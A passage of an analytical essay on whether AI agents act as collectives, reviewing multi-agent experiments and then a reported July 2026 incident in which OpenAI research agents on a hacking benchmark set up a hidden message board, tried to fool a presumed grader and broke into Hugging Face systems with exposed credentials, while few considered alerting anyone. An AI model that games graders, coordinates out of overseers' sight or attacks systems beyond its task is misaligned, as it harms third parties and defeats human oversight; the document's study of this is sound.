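Of these failures, only misunderstandings between agents require a team, since a single agent can also have unclear instructions or fail to check its work. The collection is useful for building better teams, but because it covers only team failures, it can't show that teams fail more often than single agents.

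Cemri and colleagues don't expect better models alone to solve these problems. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they warn that even "organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed". This is true of people, but more capable agents might notice a flawed structure sooner and reorganise themselves. We can't tell from the older records whether they would.

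*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that "fail incompetently", because they are unreliable, from agents that "fail competently", by skilfully pursuing their own goals in ways that cause trouble for everyone. Many of the failures it describes are of the first kind. These limit what a group of agents can do now, but are very weak evidence about whether more reliable agents would act as one.

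### Copies that make the same mistakes

Agents can lose the benefit of voting if they talk to each other first. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a minority view that was correct. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These two cases show that conformity can happen, but not how common it is.

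Copies of one model may make the same mistakes even if they never communicate. Suppose all the agents give the same answer on some fraction of questions and answer independently on the rest, and each agent is right 70% of the time in both cases.

| Questions on which all agents answer alike | Accuracy of 3 agents | Accuracy of 11 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 92.2% |
| Half | 74.2% | 81.1% |
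| Nine in ten | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| All | 70.0% | 70.0% |

If the agents give the same answer to nine questions out of ten, eleven of them do worse than three independent ones. This is a serious problem for the hope that a collective superintelligence could consist of a vast number of copies. Their similarity may reduce conflicts over goals, but it also makes their answers less useful to one another. The similarity matters less when the copies divide up a task, since a thousand copies can still search a thousand libraries.

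Combining different models may not solve this problem, because they may be more alike than they seem. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 language models questions with no single right answer. Each model answered each of 100 questions 50 times, and a program scored how similar the answers were, with 1 as the closest possible match. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help.

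Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The researchers warn that a team of different models may not be truly diverse if the models share much of their training.

The original study's similarity scores are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Randomly chosen answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those answers didn't share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more similar than answers that shared a question but expressed different ideas.

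Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the instructions made the answers more diverse. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but leave open whether one exists. Neither group collected answers from people, many of whom would probably compare time to a river too.

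To learn how much a vote helps, researchers would need to record how often models are wrong about the same questions. Even a reliable measure of how similar their answers are would not be enough, because two models could write the same slogans but make mistakes on different sums, or write very different essays with the same factual error.

Agents can also produce similar output without sharing a purpose. Agents working for two rival greeting-card companies might both write that time is a river while still trying to outsell each other. People who do share a purpose, such as a surgeon and an anaesthetist, can do quite different things.

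Mixing models can also make a group less accurate. Diversity helps a vote only if the different members are nearly as good as the best one. For example, if three independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time, which is worse than one agent that is right 70% of the time. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web searches. The centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points below similar teams made up only of the stronger model, while the decentralised ones scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

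### Conventions without a leader

Agents can also become more alike by interacting with one another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with a game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They paired 24 copies of a model at random and had each copy choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings but no information that it belonged to a larger group.

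The groups nevertheless settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took no more than about 15 rounds, and even groups of 200 reached agreement. Nobody had told the agents to agree as a group, but the points gave them a reason to match whoever they met.

Groups also developed preferences that their members didn't start with. In one test, agents could choose only Q or M, and a new agent running on Llama 3.1 chose each about half the time. After a match, agents nearly always kept the same letter, and after a failure they nearly always switched. A bias towards M appeared by the third meeting. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q chose M 85% of the time, but agents that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. As more agents chose M, M became more likely to produce a match, so the group moved further towards it.

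A company that tested only new, isolated agents would have missed this preference. The experiment therefore supports Schneider and Kilian's warning that testing each system separately isn't enough. A preference for a letter is harmless, but the researchers suggest that groups could form biased conventions about people in a similar way.

Once a group had settled, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. In one case, a single agent in a group of 48 (2%) was enough to change the convention. In another, it took 67%. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. A person who wanted to influence a group of AI agents might therefore need to control very few of them, though this would depend on the model and the convention.

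A convention is much weaker than a common goal. Drivers in Britain all keep left, but they are going to different places. The experiment also couldn't test whether a group would abandon a bad convention, because neither letter was worth more than the other. Researchers could test this by making one letter worth twice as many points after the group had settled on the other. If the group didn't switch, it would be stuck like the thousand copies that kept the old file format.

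### Groups that guess a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for a stronger kind of coordination, in which agents take on different roles. In his game, each agent names a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's numbers and don't know how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

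Identical agents do badly at this game. If ten agents always choose the same number, their total is a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 103. They may swing between 100 and 110 indefinitely. To win, some agents have to keep their number while others change theirs.

Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 under each of three sets of instructions. The first set contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent an invented personality, including a name, an occupation and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The agents' responses reflected their personalities. For example, one agent justified its opening number by citing its experience of corralling cattle.

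He then measured synergy, which is information that the agents' choices carry together but not separately. For example, suppose two people each toss a coin, and a lamp lights up only if the coins differ. Seeing one coin gives no clue about the lamp, but seeing both settles it. One of Riedl's tests calculates

S = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′),

where V is the group's present error, V′ is its next error and Xₖ is agent k's present choice. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A positive S means that the group's error is a better guide to its own future than the members' choices are when their separate contributions are added up.

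Only about 3.5% of the groups passed this test individually at the usual significance level, no more than chance would produce. But the pooled results were clearly positive under all three sets of instructions. Riedl's argument therefore depends on many small effects and on his other tests, some of which show a bigger difference between the instructions.

In one of those tests, the choices of three agents helped predict the group's next error only when the agents had been told to think about one another. Their roles were also most distinct under those instructions. But the choices of three agents gave almost no information beyond what the most informative pair gave. Riedl infers that each agent was adjusting to the shared feedback rather than forming more complicated partnerships.

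Better coordination did not clearly make the groups more successful, since success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor alignment predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents the experiment as a way to check claims that a group is greater than the sum of its parts, which researchers often make too easily when a team outperforms one agent.

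Riedl did not try to show that a team beats a single agent, and the game is poorly suited to showing this because one agent could search for the number without having to coordinate. In 7,150 preliminary runs with groups of 3 to 15, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Three other models did about as well as GPT-4.1 in the main game. A much smaller Llama model mostly kept swinging between too high and too low, and agents running on Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in endless loops.

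The experiment shows that a short instruction can make separate agents behave more like a unit. But the instructions also gave every agent the same goal, so the group didn't have to develop one. Riedl's measures describe patterns in what the agents did, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues would ask how the group behaves when someone changes its members' goals. If Riedl had told five of the agents to aim for a higher number, the coordinated group might have split immediately.

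### Collusion

Collusion would be better evidence of unity that nobody had asked for. Agents collude when they secretly coordinate against the interests of the people they work for or of outsiders. The agents in the letter and number games did not collude, because they coordinated in ways the experimenters had rewarded or requested.

Jørgensen and colleagues cite research suggesting that a group of agents could get round safeguards by combining abilities that are harmless separately. This is a real danger, but it doesn't require the agents to have a purpose of their own, because one person could direct the group. They also cite research in which agents competing for a shared resource quickly used it up. Those agents weren't united enough to protect their own interests, let alone to conspire.

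It can be hard to tell collusion from independent reactions. If two shops use AI agents to set prices and both raise them, the agents may be cooperating or may both have noticed that demand is high. To test this, a researcher could offer one agent a reward for cutting its price. If the other agent responded with a short price war and both then returned to the high price, that would suggest a stable arrangement. Even then, the two might cooperate only on prices.

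### What short tasks leave out

In all these experiments, researchers chose the members, set the goal and decided when to stop. Riedl's groups ended once they found the number. The agents in the letter game could remember only five meetings, so an agent might have no record of how its group's convention began. None of the agents had to decide whether to stay in the group, whom to recruit or how to spend the group's money.

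A lasting collective would face all of these decisions. If agents worked together for months, they might learn each other's strengths and divide the work better. Copies might also diverge as they accumulated different memories. Short experiments can't show which is more likely. Experiments on groups of ten also can't show much about the tens of thousands of agents at work inside Anthropic, since problems that are rare in a small group may be constant in a large one.

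In a better test, researchers would give a large group of agents a budget and several months of work, replace its members one by one, and then cancel the task. If the agents stopped, they were probably only pursuing the researchers' goal. If they kept the group going, recruited new members and spent the remaining money on something nobody had requested, that would be much stronger evidence that the group had goals of its own. The experiment would be dangerous with highly capable agents, so researchers would probably have to use weaker ones or restrict what the group could do. Either choice would make the result less informative about the collectives that people worry about most.

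## What groups of AI agents have done without being told to

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to talk to one another, and about 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had asked these agents to form a group, whereas in the experiments on teams, researchers had chosen the members and set a common goal. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

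### An impossible test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw didn't allow a break-in. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% came from those 198.

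OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on the test on 7 July, some with enough computing budget to run for days. All could fetch software from the same internal storage system. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 decided its task was impossible, noticed traces of other agents in the storage system, and left a note there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

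They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper describing the test, and concluded that a grader would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. So hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the grader. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a grader of that kind, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

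### The attack

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other organisations. The agents were looking for records there that would show how the grader worked. On 10 July, one of them found login details for Hugging Face that people had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's systems to disclose private files. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon they began running their own commands on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

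At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, when agents were breaking further into its own systems. The next day it connected this to the attack on Hugging Face and started to contain the agents. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work using that family of research models, but OpenAI later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

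### How far the agents acted as one

Hugging Face first described the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hundreds of agents therefore looked like a single attacker from the outside. This is some evidence that they were one agent under the test Jørgensen and colleagues proposed, in which a group is one agent if a model of a single actor predicts its behaviour. But Hugging Face saw only the attack, not the arguments on the message board.

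Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
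| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the software it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check the labels behind these figures carefully. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions.

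On either account, the agents shared a method more than a goal, since each wanted to pass its own test and a way to fool the grader would have helped them all. If OpenAI had told half the agents that nobody would read their records, agents that cared only about their own scores would have submitted their flags and left, while agents that also cared about the group would have told the others first. Much of what they did fits caring about the group as well. Agents gave away discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some handed over their notes as their time ran out.

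The agents did divide the work among themselves. About ten hours after the board started, PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to that coordinator. During the attack, other agents took over as coordinators and assigned members to specialised jobs.

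The agents also invented rules. They posted HOLD or VETO to stop others from interfering with shared work. When a shared file vanished and its owner had gone silent, a teammate announced a countdown during which others could veto, then replaced the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and then went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who had written their messages, which a single agent would not need to do.

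Sacrifice is better evidence of unity than sharing, because an agent loses very little by sharing. Some agents ran experiments on themselves that could ruin their chances. One volunteered to try to force its system to restart and announced the experiment to the board. Its record ends just afterwards, and it never reported back. The other agents warned each other not to repeat the test.

However, many of the volunteers had little budget left or thought the grader would disqualify them anyway. One with a large budget hesitated before reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first suggested leaving behind programs to report on the grading removed its own minutes before submitting, because the program might have endangered the agent's score. These agents gave the group some weight but also considered what they themselves stood to lose, whereas a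 unified group would have weighed only the value to the whole.

The group could survive the loss of some members, but its activity fell sharply after its coordinators stopped on 12 July. A new coordinator emerged the next day, and later agents rediscovered the board and copied the practice of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the storage system. Written records let newcomers continue the work of agents that no longer existed, much as an organisation's files do.

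The agents that Wijk and colleagues quote reacted individually when Hugging Face cut them off. One assumed the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. Another told the board that a login no longer worked.

### The agents that held back

Only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents used the main board. Most of the others probably never found it, so their absence doesn't mean they refused to join the attack. A better measure of willingness comes from 533 agents that were on the board before the attack began. More than 90% of them took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

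One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the third agent obeyed. So the group responded to dissent about its methods at least once.

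Dissent about the attack itself had little effect. Many agents recognised that it was outside their task. One acknowledged this in its reasoning, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that three to six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as though it were the proper authority.

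### Copies with the same training

About 95% of the attackers ran on a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but with its usual safeguards against hacking turned off. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In training, models normally collaborated through an official tool. OpenAI believes they generalised from this tool to channels of their own, and that in rare cases training then rewarded them for using those channels.

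Nobody told the agents to build a message board or attack a company, but their training had taught them that working with other agents is useful. One OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that the agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions, but the investigators weren't asked to look into this.

The agents probably benefited from being copies of one model. They often seemed to understand messages so terse that a stranger would have struggled with them. Genewein and colleagues expected copies of one model to have fewer conflicts than people do. The incident broadly fits this, although the agents had some quarrels over who had overwritten whose work. But the incident can't show how agents from rival companies, with different training and tasks, would treat one another.

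### Crowds that may not be groups

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* reports that it had more than two million registered agents, which could post, comment and vote. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) notes that some observers saw the site as a possible "liftoff" moment for AI agents. But the agents had no common task, and the paper concludes that the site may be "largely a thin simulacrum of human online behavior", without sustained exchanges. Alternatively, it suggests, agents may have a social life that looks very different from human conversation.

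*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the number of interactions on Moltbook grew with the number of agents at about the same rate as in human networks. On other measures, the site was at the extreme edge of the human range. For example, the best-connected agents tended to interact with agents that had few connections.

It is also hard to know who wrote the posts. People set up the agents and could tell them what to say. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database had let anyone take control of any agent on the site. A dramatic post might therefore have come from the agent itself, its owner or a stranger. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) raises a similar question about the network's structure, which could have come from the agents' own interactions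 or from outside promotion and coordination.

OpenAI's message board had far fewer agents than Moltbook but much clearer signs that they influenced one another. On 11 July, hundreds of agents changed what they were doing after one posted a method that worked. Large numbers of agents or messages are weak evidence of a collective if the messages don't change what the agents do next.

In a later case, about 40 agents started probing Epoch AI's website on 20 October, according to AndreyEx's Russian-language report *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. A company called Trajectory Labs had told them to obtain the official answers to maths problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. The company said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this. The reported behaviour doesn't require coordination, since agents with the same instructions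 could each arrive at the same website independently.

### What the investigators could establish

The July reports show that a large group of agents can organise itself within days and carry out an attack that the agents' makers didn't want. They also give an unusually full account of how this happened. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and estimate that these cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

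But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, to read most of the material. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. They also couldn't tell how much the coordination helped. The group did things no lone agent could have done, but it never found a general way to fool the grader.

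OpenAI set the scope of the investigation in an agreement with METR and Redwood. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR has said that an investigation covering such questions could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported.

Readers also can't tell from an incident report how often such groups form, because that would require a count of similar tests in which agents could have organised but didn't. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and people have reported such boards among other companies' agents. The computer scientist David Duvenaud has said that some other incidents never became public, according to Denar's Macedonian report *Повеќе од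 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*.

The reports also don't show whether the group would have lasted. It lost its coordinators after just over three days, apparently because something outside the group stopped them. With another month, it might have recruited every new agent that OpenAI launched or collapsed because of false alarms and conflicting orders.

### An early warning or a failure of containment

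OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent models faced impossible tasks and received messages that led them astray. There is a good case that the incident was mainly a failure of containment, because the agents shared a storage system that wasn't designed to keep its users apart, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure their full abilities. In later tests, running the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software reduced their tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions.

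People also missed chances to stop it. On 27 June, responders at OpenAI traced suspicious activity to agents using an earlier message board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such signs. A Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

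One of the three independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". In its report, OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" and says it expects human attackers to use such collectives deliberately.

The two readings are compatible because the evidence supports each for a different part of what happened. The communication doesn't look like a one-off. It began in May, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking, when an agent that needed a file on proteins left a note asking others to upload it. After OpenAI wiped the earlier board on 6 July, agents on the new test were communicating again within two days. The attack depended on more unusual conditions, including hacking tasks, missing safeguards and several days without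 interruption.

Better containment would make another attack like this less likely, but it wouldn't remove the tendencies behind it. OpenAI says persistence is crucial for complex tasks and that it trains its models to communicate so they can work faster. It therefore has good reasons to keep developing both of the abilities the agents used against Hugging Face.

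## Joining human minds to machines and to one another

OpenAI's agents needed only a shared storage system to start acting as a group. People have had much better ways to exchange messages for decades, and some writers think these tools have already begun to turn humanity and its machines into one organism. Others expect a more literal merger, with implants that connect brains to computers or to other brains.

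### The global brain and Metaman

The writer Peter Russell coined the term "global brain" in 1982, and the Belgian researcher Francis Heylighen later developed the idea into a scientific hypothesis. In his account, the internet increasingly ties its users into one system that processes information for the whole planet, with web pages acting as neurons and links as synapses. In 1996 he and Johan Bollen proposed algorithms that would let the web learn by strengthening the links people used most, much as connections in the brain grow stronger with use.

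Heylighen also expects a "metasystem transition", an evolutionary step in which separate systems start to pursue goals together as one larger system, as single cells did when they combined into animals. In *Metaman* (1993), the biophysicist Gregory Stock argued that humanity and its technology already form a single organism, which he called Metaman. In his account, people are its cells, libraries its memory, transport its nervous system and the mass media its consciousness. Stock thought Metaman would overcome floods and famines and might one day reproduce in space.

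One reviewer, Kenneth Haygood, complained that Stock gave evidence for his idea but didn't examine the forces working against it. Another, Patric Hedlund, pointed to the wars in Yugoslavia, where people were using Metaman's supposed organs, such as roads and television stations, to fight one another. The comparison with cells also leaves out why cells cooperate. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, so most of them gain nothing by harming the rest, whereas two people on the same network may gain a great deal by harming each other.

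A network can also process information without having goals of its own. When an undersea cable breaks, the internet reroutes traffic. Engineers designed it to do this, however purposeful it looks, and the traffic may include orders from both sides in a war. To pass the test that Jørgensen and colleagues proposed, the internet would need a goal that predicted how it would respond to interference. It is hard to think of one that would predict more than the repair of its own connections.

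Whether a network could have experiences is a separate question. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China each doing the job of one neuron and signalling to one another by radio. The nation would process information as a brain does, but many people find it hard to believe that it could feel pain. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if consciousness is purely physical, the United States is probably conscious already. Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, note that this would make nearly everyone part of a group mind. Discovering that a country is conscious would be remarkable, but it wouldn't change who controls the United States, since Congress would still pass laws and people would still disagree about them.

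Critics of the global brain worry that it would make people more alike and easier to monitor. Its defenders reply that groups are intelligent only if their members think independently. The experiments on voting by AI agents support this claim, since copies that made the same mistakes gained little from voting together. This is a reason to protect diversity, but it doesn't show that the internet will do so.

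### Kurzweil's forecast and Musk's argument

Vinge included links between people and computers among his routes to superhuman intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect brains to computers in the 2030s. He expected most human thinking to eventually take place outside the skull, and human intelligence to grow about a millionfold by 2045. Kurzweil bases his dates largely on the falling price of computing power, but cheaper chips don't make it much easier to reach billions of living cells without damaging them.

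Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, wants to merge people with machines for a more defensive reason. He expects AI to overtake people in most fields and considers this a threat to humanity's existence. He thinks people are held back by how slowly they speak and type, and that a faster link to computers would keep them relevant for longer.

Silicon Valley calls the expected union of human and artificial intelligence "the merge". Vance applies the term to Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, writing in *The Merge* that he would have AI "fused right into his brain". This overstates what the implant does. Electrodes in Arbaugh's motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, detect what movement he intends, and software uses the signals to move a cursor. For a man paralysed from the neck down, this is a huge gain. But he uses the cursor for the same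 things as anyone with a mouse, such as sending messages and playing games.

### What implants could do by late 2026

Arbaugh received his implant in January 2024. Reuters reported that Neuralink had 21 trial participants two years later, up from 12 in September 2025. By November 2026 the company had worked with more than 30, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. US regulators had just allowed it to start a larger type of trial, which could support a later application to sell the device. Progress has been much slower than Musk forecast in July 2024, when he predicted a thousand patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

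In October 2026 Neuralink announced that one participant had used its implant to control a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, up from the company's previous record of 10.39. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, and the measure combines speed and accuracy in selecting targets. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026) reports Neuralink's claim that an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10. But Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that laboratories use different tasks and calculations, and that these results come from the company itself.

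Three patients in a 2017 study of earlier implants reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The best rate has roughly tripled in nine years, if the tests are comparable at all. At that pace, an implant would take about 90 more years to reach a million bits per second, a thousandth of the speed of a fast office network. Musk expects gains of "orders of magnitude" much sooner. A new design could achieve this, but the patients' results so far don't show such growth.

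Other implants restore typing and speech. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, who can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch through a device from the BrainGate trial. In another study, a paralysed participant typed 22 words per minute and got 1.6% of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Both devices depend on the user trying to speak or move, and can't search someone's memory for opinions.

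Technology for putting information into the brain is less advanced. Neuralink's vision implant, Blindsight, would send images from a camera to the visual cortex as electrical pulses. Musk said a person would receive one before the end of 2025, but Clubic reports that the company has never implanted it in a person and has published results only from monkeys. Other research groups have made blind volunteers see simple shapes by stimulating the same part of the brain, but this is far simpler than transmitting an idea.

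### Brain-to-brain experiments

Researchers have already sent signals from one human brain to another without surgery. In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014) had pairs of people play a computer game together. When one person imagined moving a hand, sensors on the scalp detected it. A magnetic pulse to the other person's motor cortex then made that person's hand move, giving the sender very limited control over it.

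*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) extended this to five groups of three, with each person in a different room. Each group played a game like Tetris in which a block had to fill a gap. Two senders could see both the block and the gap. The receiver could see only the block but had to decide whether to turn it.

A sender looked at a light flashing 17 times per second to say "turn it", or at one flashing 15 times per second to say "don't". The brain's electrical activity follows the rhythm of the light, so sensors on the scalp could detect which one the sender was watching. A magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head then passed on the decision. A strong pulse made the receiver see a flash of light, which meant yes, while a weaker one produced no flash, which meant no. The receiver also chose by looking at a light, and everyone had a second chance to correct a mistake.

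On average, the groups got 13 of 16 blocks right (81%), compared with the 50% they could expect by guessing. The researchers also made one sender in each group unreliable by reversing that sender's message in 10 of the 16 rounds, and the receivers gradually learned to rely on the other sender.

BrainNet shows that a signal can pass between brains, but the signal carried very little information. Each sender could pass on at most one bit at a time. Judging by how well the senders' decisions matched the receiver's, the reliable sender conveyed only about a third of a bit on average, and the unreliable sender about a twentieth. The paper's own estimate of statistical bias suggests that most of that twentieth was an artifact of the bias.

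The receiver also had to know beforehand what a flash meant, and a message on the screen identified its sender. A lamp in the receiver's room could have given the same signal. The most interesting result was that receivers learned whom to trust. This is evidence that the three people were still separate minds judging one another.

In animals, researchers have used electrodes implanted in the brain. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a review of such work, describes a link between the brains of two rats on different continents. In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015), two or three monkeys steered a virtual arm together. In one version, one monkey moved the arm from side to side and another moved it up and down. With long training, activity in the monkeys' brains became more closely correlated. But a computer combined their signals, and the monkeys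 received information only through their ordinary senses. Coordination can develop without a direct link between brains, as it does in rowers who practise together.

### How much a faster link could carry

Linguists who compared 17 languages found that speech carries about 39 bits per second on average, with faster languages packing less into each syllable. A megabyte is 8 million bits. Someone speaking at that rate would therefore need

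8,000,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 205,000 seconds,

or about 57 hours, to pass one on.

| Link | Bits per second | Time to send one megabyte |
|---|---|---|
| BrainNet, two senders to one receiver | about 0.1 | over 2 years |
| Best patient in the 2017 implant study | 3.7 | 25 days |
| Neuralink's record | 11.32 | 8 days |
| Speech | 39 | 57 hours |
| Paradromics' implant, in sheep | 200 | 11 hours |
| Two computers on a fast office network | 1,000,000,000 | 0.008 seconds |

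The BrainNet figure assumes that two bits took 18 seconds, with ten seconds to read the senders' choices and eight between the two pulses. The figure of 200 comes from the implant company Paradromics, which reports in its *Clinical Study* that its device exceeded 200 bits per second in a benchmark test on sheep. The test shows how much data the hardware can carry, but not how quickly a patient could communicate with it.

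The table exaggerates how slow speech is for some purposes. Text files use more bits than their words need, so a person could read a megabyte of plain text, about 170,000 words, aloud in about 19 hours. Two people who know each other well also need fewer words. A couple may need only "the usual place" to arrange an evening.

Even so, two AI agents can exchange a whole book in less time than a person takes to say its title. An implant as fast as speech would greatly help someone who can't talk, but it would barely narrow the gap in communication speed between people and computers.

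### Two children who share sensations

The brains of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006, are far better connected than any that engineers have linked. The twins share part of their skull, and a bridge of tissue joins their thalami, which relay signals from the senses to the rest of the brain. Their family and doctors have reported that each can perceive some of what the other sees and feels. In one story, one twin ate ketchup and the other, who disliked it, tried to wipe the taste from her own tongue.

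Most of what the public knows about these twins comes from relatives, doctors and journalists, and little controlled testing has been published. Twins who spend every minute together may also pick up cues from each other's tiny movements. But these twins do share tissue, which makes the reports more believable than similar stories about ordinary twins.

If the reports are right, two people can share sensations without becoming one person. The twins have different tastes and temperaments, and they argue. Even in the ketchup story, they react differently to the same taste. Danaher and Petersen mention the nineteenth-century conjoined twins Chang and Eng Bunker, who had very different personalities, though their brains weren't connected.

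The two halves of an ordinary brain are the best evidence on the other side. A thick bundle of nerve fibres called the corpus callosum joins them, and together they normally make one person. The philosopher Paul Churchland suggested that two people's brains might learn to communicate through a similar link. But the halves of a brain grow up together, in one body that can go to only one place at a time. The Hogans' brains also grew up together, though with a narrower connection and two bodies, so neither case shows what would happen if people linked their brains as adults.

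### Why a link wouldn't merge minds by itself

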